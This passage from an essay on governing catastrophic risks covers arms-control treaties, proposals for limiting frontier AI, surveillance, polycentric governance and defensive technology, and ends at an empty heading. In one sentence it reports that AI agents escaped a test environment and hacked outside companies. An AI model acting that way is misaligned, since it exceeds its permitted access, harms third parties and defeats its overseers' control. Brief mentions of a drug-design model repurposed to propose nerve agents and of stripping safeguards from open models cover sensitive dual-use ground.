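The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. Inspection is mostly accounting. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, and install cameras and seals. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aim to notice within a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

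The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally inspected only what a state declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret bomb programme partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors were visiting. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites and lets them test dust for traces of nuclear work. More than 140 states have accepted it.

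The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to keep North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, even though inspectors caught it cheating. Their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning, but none was willing to risk a war to stop it.

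The treaty is also openly unequal. The five nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Most other states have accepted its terms anyway, probably because they would feel less safe if their neighbours had nuclear weapons too.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, partly because the Soviet Union wouldn't admit them and partly because Western governments thought the weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme later employed tens of thousands of people.

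When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on tainted meat, and foreign scientists argued about that explanation for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had found the official story plausible, took a team there in 1992. The team found that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant on the same day.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Negotiators spent six years on a system of inspections before the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Inspections could indeed miss cheats, because a tank that grows bacteria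 for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a cheat could clean it before an inspector arrived. Even so, few states have openly defended germ weapons since the convention took effect in 1975, so the ban probably deters some governments.

Frontier AI falls between the nuclear and biological cases. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy, and it leaves no airborne trace that a foreign monitoring station could measure.

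### A cap on training

Proposals for limiting frontier AI fall into four main groups.

| Proposal | Who acts | What it limits | How others check | What a violator faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training treaty** | The United States, China and other members | The amount of computing used to train a model | Inspectors monitor large groups of chips | Loss of chip supplies, sanctions, possibly force |
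| **Checks on chips and data centres** | Chipmakers, data-centre owners and governments | Nothing alone, but they can support any limit on computing | Records, location checks and visits | Locked or withheld chips |
| **Threatened sabotage** | Rival great powers | A rival's attempt to dominate through AI | Spying | A cyberattack on the project or an attack on its data centre |
| **Domestic law** | One country's legislature and regulators | How fast and how carefully each developer works | Auditors and resident evaluators | Fines or an order to stop |

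One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon. The draft, which Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those above 10²². States would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

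These numbers make sense because large training runs need many chips. In practice an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the cap, while a data centre with 100,000 would take about seven hours. Inspectors could therefore ignore nearly all the world's computers and watch the few places where a forbidden run could finish quickly.

A fixed cap on training computation would become steadily looser, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, five years from now 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes about 180 times as many today. To keep the cap from loosening, the draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which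 is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

The leading country would also give up the most under a cap, because it would lose its advantage, while a country in second place might fear that the treaty would keep it there. Either might prefer to sign and cheat. The draft treaty includes force as a last resort, but a threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is about as hard to believe as a threat to bomb one of its nuclear plants.

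### Checking the chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check compliance with a cap on AI training without revealing the models. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced each fingerprint. The inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched.

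Inspectors can catch a large secret project by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the 10,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run uses only 1,000 chips, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. A chip could help prove its location by replying to a coded message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. This would expose a chip on the wrong continent, though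 it wouldn't show what the chip was doing.

The supply of new chips is easier to monitor because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Monitoring will get harder as China learns to make better chips with its own equipment, so a registry would be easier to set up now than later.

Mistrust is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, which the company denied. A government that suspects ordinary chips of containing back doors is unlikely to welcome chips designed to report to inspectors. Armed forces also use data centres, and they won't want a rival to learn what they run there. The two sides would probably have to design the checking equipment together or test each other's.

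### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres if those failed. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying to build such an AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the situation of the great powers.

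Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival has two reasons to attack the project. The rival may end up at the builder's mercy if the project succeeds, and may die along with everyone else if the builder loses control of the AI. To make the threat of attack safer, they want states to announce in advance what they would do at each stage and to build data centres far from cities.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage of an AI project has to come before the project succeeds, while the evidence is still unclear, and it has to work. Suppose the builder values success at 100 and losing its data centre at −20. It can then expect to gain from trying unless sabotage has more than an 83% chance of stopping it. A rival with a 90% chance of noticing the project, and a 90% chance of stopping it once noticed, has only an 81% chance overall, which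 is too low to deter the builder. The threat of a wider war would deter the builder more, but the builder might doubt that its rival would start one.

A rival could also attack the wrong project. Suppose twenty big projects run in a year and one is a real attempt at dominance. If spies recognise a real attempt 90% of the time but also flag 10% of harmless projects, they will on average flag about one real attempt and two harmless projects. If the rival attacked every flagged project, about two in three strikes would hit a harmless one, such as a company training a better chatbot.

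Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never replaced it. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon had more running than before. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The IAEA then lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

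Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that frightened states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to agree on some rules. That is a good argument for hotlines and for keeping data centres away from cities, but a weaker one for relying on the threat of sabotage. A builder that expects an attack will want to hide its work or spread it over many sites, which would also defeat inspections. The country that falls behind has the strongest reason to attack, but it may also be the least able to.

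### Slowing developers at home

A country can pass a law without waiting for its rivals, and in 2026 people inside the AI companies began to ask for one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause in AI. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

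A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026). The letter asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI supported the effort and said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Signing committed nobody to slow down, so the number of signatures shows how widespread the worry is but not how much revenue the companies would give up.

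In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, "embedded evaluators" who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

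A waiting period would bind every American developer, so none would lose customers to a less careful American rival. But it would not bind foreign developers. Suppose an American company is 180 days ahead of a foreign one, and each takes 180 days to build a new generation of models. A wait of 75 days per generation would stretch the American cycle to 255 days, and the foreign company would release the third new generation first. If a shortage of chips also stretched the foreign company's cycle to 255 days, the American company would keep its lead. This helps explain why Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking safety cooperation with China. It also shows why Chinese officials might see the plan as a way of keeping them behind.

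The size of the penalty also matters. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Fines are up to $1 million per violation, which a company earning billions could treat as a business expense. Officials with the power to stop a training run would be much harder to ignore, but they would have to understand the run about as well as the company did.

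### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applies the term to Amodei's November plan in Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) similarly asks who would benefit most from the rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

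Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw a different conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He also points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

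A leading company can gain from rules that burden everyone. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as California does for its strictest duties. A wait that applies only to much stronger models would also burden the leading companies most, at least at first.

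DuPont also stood to profit from the limits on CFCs that it supported, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. A company's motives are a reason to keep it from writing the detailed rules, such as who counts as a qualified auditor, but they aren't evidence of whether a slower pace would make people safer.

### The White House accord

The US government chose voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all three.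 The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

In December the companies accepted some dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting |

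The accord sets no date for finishing an audit. It also doesn't limit what a company may train, so a signatory can meet every deadline without slowing down. That makes the accord easy to keep, and probably explains why rivals agreed on it so quickly.

The reliability of audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had been hiring their own pollution auditors. Many of these auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked a sample of their work. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less. AI companies could adopt the same arrangement, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor.

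The government has sources of information besides the companies' auditors. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let a federal centre evaluate early versions of their models before release. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Evaluators who see several companies' models could notice a dangerous trend that no single company would report, though they would still need the power to act on it.

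### Washington and Beijing

The American position on international rules has been inconsistent. At a summit in India in February 2026, the president's science adviser called for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States still joined more than 80 countries in signing the summit's declaration, as MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) reports. The declaration favours voluntary measures led by industry, so signing it committed the United States to little.

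When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely, except that the American one says "super intelligence". The two leaders sounded less alike. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. (Sputnik is a Russian state news service.)

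The agreement doesn't limit anyone's AI, but an incident channel can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union established their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, while both were still building missiles. If a Chinese data centre failed, Chinese officials might wonder whether Americans had sabotaged it. A quick, believable explanation could prevent a dangerous response, although a government that had sabotaged it would offer an explanation too.

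The United States and China also accuse each other of copying models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). China's commerce ministry had already said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

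The best public evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. In a separate review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

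Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It weakens any agreement based on counting chips. A country that can train its model on the outputs of a rival's needs less computing to catch up, so a cap on training or a ban on chip sales restrains it less. A leading company can protect itself by keeping its best models private, but outsiders then know less about what it has built, and its rivals have more reason to fear the worst.

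### What the United Nations has done

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, with 117 countries in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The first dialogue opened on July 6 in Geneva, where the Secretary-General called for a global system to govern AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart over the summer.

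The UN panel summarises research without telling governments what to do, and it has no power to inspect laboratories. The Montreal Protocol also relies on scientific panels, but it requires its members to review the treaty's limits regularly in light of the scientists' findings. The UN panel's work is not tied to any such limits. It could still help by narrowing the uncertainty about when AI becomes dangerous, since groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperated much better when they knew where the danger began. The panel would need test results that companies now keep private to do this.

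### Rules for one developer or for the race

The White House accord deals almost entirely with individual developers. Each company promises to check its own work, whatever the others do, and the accord gives none of them a reason to slow down. Audits could prevent some accidents, but they would do little about a race in which every company passes its audit and still moves too fast.

A domestic law with a waiting period eases competition among a country's developers because it applies to all of them. It works even if they distrust one another, provided that regulators can see what each is doing. But it may intensify competition with other countries by giving a foreign rival a chance to catch up. A training treaty addresses both domestic and international competition, since governments would restrain one another and their own companies, but it also needs the most trust. Better checks on chips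 would reduce the trust it needs, but they wouldn't give a country that expects to win any reason to sign.

Threatened sabotage affects only competition between states. Companies could keep racing one another until a foreign government decided that one of them had gone too far. The threat requires no trust, but it makes secrecy more valuable, and countries that cannot carry out sabotage have no part in the bargain.

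A domestic law could also include an offer to other countries. Congress might impose a short wait on American developers and lengthen it if China adopted a similar rule that both sides could check. A conditional commitment like this can remove the temptation to cheat. The first step would have to be small enough for the United States to risk taking alone, much as the ozone treaty began by halving CFCs rather than banning them. But the ozone negotiators could measure the air over every country, while American and Chinese officials can't yet verify a pause in each other's laboratories.

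## Resilience, defensive technology and dispersed governance

Bostrom (2019) thinks a vulnerable world would need control at two levels. Preventive policing would let states stop any person or small group from doing something highly illegal, even if punishment wouldn't deter them. This would be needed because a treaty between the United States and China wouldn't stop a lone chemist who had found an easy way to kill a million people. Strong global governance would force states to cooperate where their vital security is at stake.

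### A camera round every neck

To illustrate preventive policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software scans for suspicious movements and objects and passes doubtful cases to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. At $140 per person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, just under 1% of world output.

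False alarms might be manageable. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 100,000 each day, officers would have to check about 80,000 innocent people. Missed attackers matter more. If 8,000 people wanted to destroy civilisation and the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would get through. The world could survive the destruction of eight cities, but it might not survive eight releases of a virus that kills billions.

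A world authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect those states as intrusively as necessary. It would also have to overrule any country that refused to monitor its citizens, even one whose constitution protects privacy, because a single gap in surveillance might be enough to allow a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that a dominant superpower could do this as well as a fair institution could. But a commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* reminds Bostrom's critics that he doesn't think every danger requires mass surveillance. Governments can limit climate change without watching individuals, for instance, because they can penalise polluters afterwards.

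One objection is that whoever controlled such a system could use it to stay in power forever. Bostrom warns of a world order with a "single point of failure". The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century ended partly because other countries existed. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Soviet leaders lost confidence when they compared their country with richer ones. A world government would face no foreign armies, and its leaders would have no other countries to compare it with.

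Suppose that dangerous inventions carry a 0.1% annual risk of devastation, and that global surveillance would cut that risk by 90% but add a 0.1% annual risk of permanent tyranny. The chance of either disaster over a century would rise from 9.5% to 10.4%. Nobody knows the real figures, but surveillance would have to be very hard to abuse to make people safer.

Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, since a government couldn't create it in the few days it might have after a dangerous discovery. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the danger, the design could require several independent bodies to approve its use, and reveal only the information needed for a decision. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but each extra approval would slow the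 response to an attack, and a government that controlled the police could replace the people who gave approval.

Other critics doubt that the remedy addresses the problem. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Manheim observes that policing wouldn't make a fragile world less fragile, because its breakdowns don't depend on anyone's motives. Bostrom accepts that it may be prudent to begin with smaller steps, such as tracking dangerous laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of its users, and protecting whistleblowers. These steps leave many dangers unaddressed, but they are much less useful to a tyrant.

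### Herders, farmers and fishers

In polycentric governance, many overlapping centres make decisions, with no single authority above them all. Much of the evidence for it comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. She studied common-pool resources such as fisheries and pastures, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is lost to the others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people who share such a resource will inevitably ruin it unless the state or private owners take charge.

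Ostrom, Burger and colleagues describe a natural experiment in *Revisiting the Commons*, on the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional system of shared pastures and seasonal moves. Russia and China settled their herders on state collectives, and China later divided the land among households. About three quarters of the Russian pasture and more than a third of the Chinese pasture became degraded, compared with only a tenth of the Mongolian. In Nepal, engineers built one modern irrigation system to replace five that farmers had made from mud, stone and trees. The new system has never reliably supplied more than two of the five villages, partly because its designers hadn't studied the farmers' rules for sharing water.

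The arrangements that lasted had several features in common, although Ostrom found no specific rule that worked everywhere. It was clear who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in them. The monitors were users or answered to them, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and people could settle disputes cheaply. Higher authorities let the users organise themselves, and larger systems had several layers of organisation. A later review of about a hundred studies found that two thirds supported this list.

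The advantage of having many centres of decision is that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. As Ostrom and colleagues put it, running separate regimes side by side doesn't make an error less likely in any one of them, but makes disaster everywhere much less likely. Suppose each regime has a 10% chance of failing badly and they fail independently:

| | One regime for everyone | Ten separate regimes |
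|---|---|---|
| **At least one fails** | 10% | 65% |
| **All fail** | 10% | One in ten billion |

The bottom row matters most for ten fisheries, because if one collapses, people can still eat fish from the other nine. But when ten countries regulate work on dangerous viruses, one escape could reach everyone, so the top row matters most. Dividing control among many regulators, which protects pastures so well, would then be worse than relying on a single competent regulator.

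### When one defector is enough

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, by Michael McGinnis and Elinor Ostrom, argues that lessons from villages apply to international cooperation because the logic is similar at both scales. The argument is most convincing for climate change, where partial efforts add up. A city that insulates its houses does some good even if other cities do nothing. *The Challenge of Climate Change* accepts that no country can solve the problem alone, but it also sees problems with waiting for a single worldwide solution.

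*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) examines how managing a commons changes when the resource is the whole planet or the danger comes from a new technology. Fishers know that they are catching fish, but most people who damage the climate do it as a by-product of something else. Overfishing also hurts the fishers who do it, while much of the harm from a global risk falls on people far away or not yet born. Stern thinks most of Ostrom's principles still apply, apart from clear boundaries, and adds others, such as investing in science and planning for rules to change. But he considers learning from experience largely infeasible. Villagers can watch a forest grow back and see what the next village did, but people have only one planet, and some damage lasts for a thousand years.

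Small first penalties can work early in the chain of events, against a laboratory that skips an inspection or a supplier that doesn't check its customers, but they are no use against someone whose first offence kills a million people. The groups that handle the most dangerous things are sometimes as small as a fishing village. For example, a 2023 survey counted 51 laboratories operating at the highest biosafety level.

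American nuclear power companies tried something like this after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They realised that another accident at any plant could close the whole industry, so they set up an institute to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade. But a government regulator could also close plants, and in 1987 it closed one in Pennsylvania where operators had been sleeping on duty. A similar arrangement might work for a handful of AI companies that fear a scandal at one of them, but it is much less likely to control people who have no licence that a regulator could take away.

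### Governing by trial and error

Kreienkamp and Pegram think governments can't design a complete solution to a complex risk in advance, because both the risk and their knowledge of it keep changing. Under adaptive governance, governments would start with an arrangement that is "good enough", set broad limits that nobody may cross, and try several small experiments at once, then expand the ones that work. They would also keep some overlapping agencies, even though this is less efficient, so that one could take over if another failed.

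Kreienkamp and Pegram's main example is COVID-19. Hong Kong and South Korea drew on their experience of earlier outbreaks, and many governments tightened and relaxed restrictions as infections rose and fell. A central plan worked less well. The World Health Organization could recommend measures but couldn't compel anyone to adopt them, and an appeal it led for $31.3 billion was still $27.9 billion short in late July 2020. Kreienkamp and Pegram still don't want to abolish such bodies, and think expert, top-down methods suit the well-defined parts of a problem, such as developing and distributing a vaccine.

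The weakness of the approach is that trial and error works only if people can survive the errors. Kreienkamp and Pegram say that experiments must be "safe-to-fail", and mention that this is doubtful for research that makes viruses more transmissible. They call controlling rogue individuals a vexing problem, and concede that no global authority can impose meaningful penalties on powerful states. Fisher and Sandberg (2022) ask which proposed forms of governance could cope with a complex network, but a form that suits the network may still lack the power to act.

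New America, a Washington think tank, asks whether complexity thinking can produce specific tools for governing AI. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* proposes institutions that evolve along with the technology. In practice this could mean a limit on training that expires after six months unless a regulator renews it in light of new test results. Such a limit wouldn't become obsolete as quickly as a fixed one, but companies could lobby against its renewal twice a year.

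### Spare parts, firebreaks and variety

If people can't prevent every failure, they can still limit the damage. One way is to build systems from modules that can keep working when the links between them fail. Bulkheads divide a ship into compartments for this reason, and some electricity grids can be split into islands that run separately. The drawback is that separate modules can't help each other. If ten hospitals each have a 10% chance of losing a generator in a given year, they need ten spares if each keeps its own, but three shared spares are enough in almost 99% of years. Sharing costs much less, but the shared spares may not be enough if a storm blocks the roads or floods all ten hospitals at once. Ideally, people could cut and restore the links between modules quickly.

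Spare capacity costs money every year and looks wasteful in most years, so firms hold too little. Finland charges a small levy on energy to fund emergency reserves, including at least six months' supply of grain. Businesses can't undercut one another by skipping the levy.

Backups protect against a shared fault only if they differ from the things they replace. Manheim mentions a rarely used method in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions written by students at two universities. The individual versions were very reliable, but across a million test runs they failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Using different teams is therefore not enough. A better backup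 does the job in a different way, as paper records do when a hospital's computers crash.

Variety among people helps for the same reason. A town where some residents can repair engines, some can grow food and some can organise a meeting can respond to a surprise in more ways than a town of equally able specialists in one trade. Kreienkamp and Pegram also want public deliberation in a crisis because residents often know about problems that experts miss.

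### Food without sunlight

A large volcanic eruption or the smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and disrupt the food supply. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause famines that kill more than five billion people, although scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

The simplest precaution is to store food. A person can live on roughly 220 kilograms of grain a year, so a year's supply for everyone would be about 1.8 billion tonnes. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost $450 billion, and if storage costs 5% of that each year, the total over ten years would be $675 billion. That much grain is about 60% of the world's annual cereal harvest, so governments that bought it quickly would push up prices and cause hunger now.

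Another approach is to work out in advance how to make food with little sunlight. Paper mills can turn wood into sugar, some bacteria produce protein from natural gas, and seaweed grows in dim light. Farmers could plant potatoes and other cool-weather crops in the tropics, and people could eat grain that now goes to animals. The main costs before a disaster would be research, pilot factories and planning.

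Suppose that the chance of a sun-blocking disaster is 0.1% a year, or about 1% over ten years, and that it would kill two billion people if nobody had prepared. The figures in this comparison are only illustrative:

| | Research and pilot factories | A year's grain for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost over ten years** | $1 billion | $675 billion |
| **Lives saved if the disaster happens** | 100 million | 1 billion |
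| **Average lives saved, given a 1% chance** | 1 million | 10 million |
| **Cost per life saved** | $1,000 | $67,500 |

American government agencies will spend more than $10 million to prevent one death, so both measures look cheap by that standard. Research is the better place to start, and would still cost only $10,000 per life if it were a tenth as effective. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, the leading advocates of such foods, estimate that preparing them would cost no more than $400 per life saved. But their estimate also covers milder disasters, and it is unclear whether governments would follow the plan in an emergency or ban exports, as several did in 2008. A modest store of grain would complement the research by feeding people while the factories started up.

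A global loss of electricity would require different preparations from a loss of sunlight. Farms would run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and yields might fall by more than a third. Factories that make protein from gas could not run. Farmers would need hand tools, draft animals and seed for crops such as beans, which supply their own nitrogen. A country that had prepared thoroughly for a loss of sunlight could be nearly helpless without power, so it makes sense to spend a little on preparing for each.

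### Protective technology first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy isn't worth making nuclear bombs easier to build. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The idea can work even if every possible technology will eventually exist, since it still matters whether a vaccine is available before the virus it protects against.

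Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more decentralised version of the idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, calling it "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He distrusts both unrestrained development and a powerful authority to control it. He favours technologies that let people protect themselves without obeying anyone, such as air filters, quick tests for infection, secure software and systems that let users add corrections to misleading posts. Air filters, for example, work without surveillance or international agreements, and they are useful against ordinary flu before any worse disease appears.

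Many technologies don't sort so neatly into attack and defence. Fabio Urbina and colleagues used AI to design medicines, and normally set it to avoid toxic molecules to protect patients. In 2022 they reported that, after a small change to make it seek toxic molecules instead, it proposed 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of these substances, which would have been much harder than designing them.

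Attack may also be easier than defence, because a defender has to protect every building while an attacker chooses one. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe pointed out in 2019 that the balance can change as both sides invest more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average, that leaves nine usable flaws if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds 50%, nine again at 90%, and about one at 99%. Better AI could therefore make software less safe for a while and then much safer. This reassurance doesn't extend to pathogens, because defenders can't find and repair all the weaknesses of the human body.

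Bostrom acknowledges that where destruction keeps its advantage, developing defences first can only buy time. Buterin seems to agree that defence may not be enough. In 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. This would take a lot of central coordination.

### How long defenders have

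A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run it, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. So the delay between the best closed models and the best open ones is roughly how long defenders have between learning of a new danger and facing it without those controls.

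Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, to calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap for cybersecurity alone at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). That figure is more relevant to attacks on software.

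Defenders get more time if companies let them use new models before release, and less if attackers can trick the closed models or steal them. Six months is plenty of time to write a software patch, but not always enough to get people to install it. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers two months later. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and governments expect replacing vulnerable encryption to take more than a decade. A lag of three to seven months could protect well-run organisations from many software attacks, but it is far too short for defences that require new factories or infrastructure. Delaying the release of the few open models that are good at something dangerous might help more than slowing all of them.

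### Machines that help people agree

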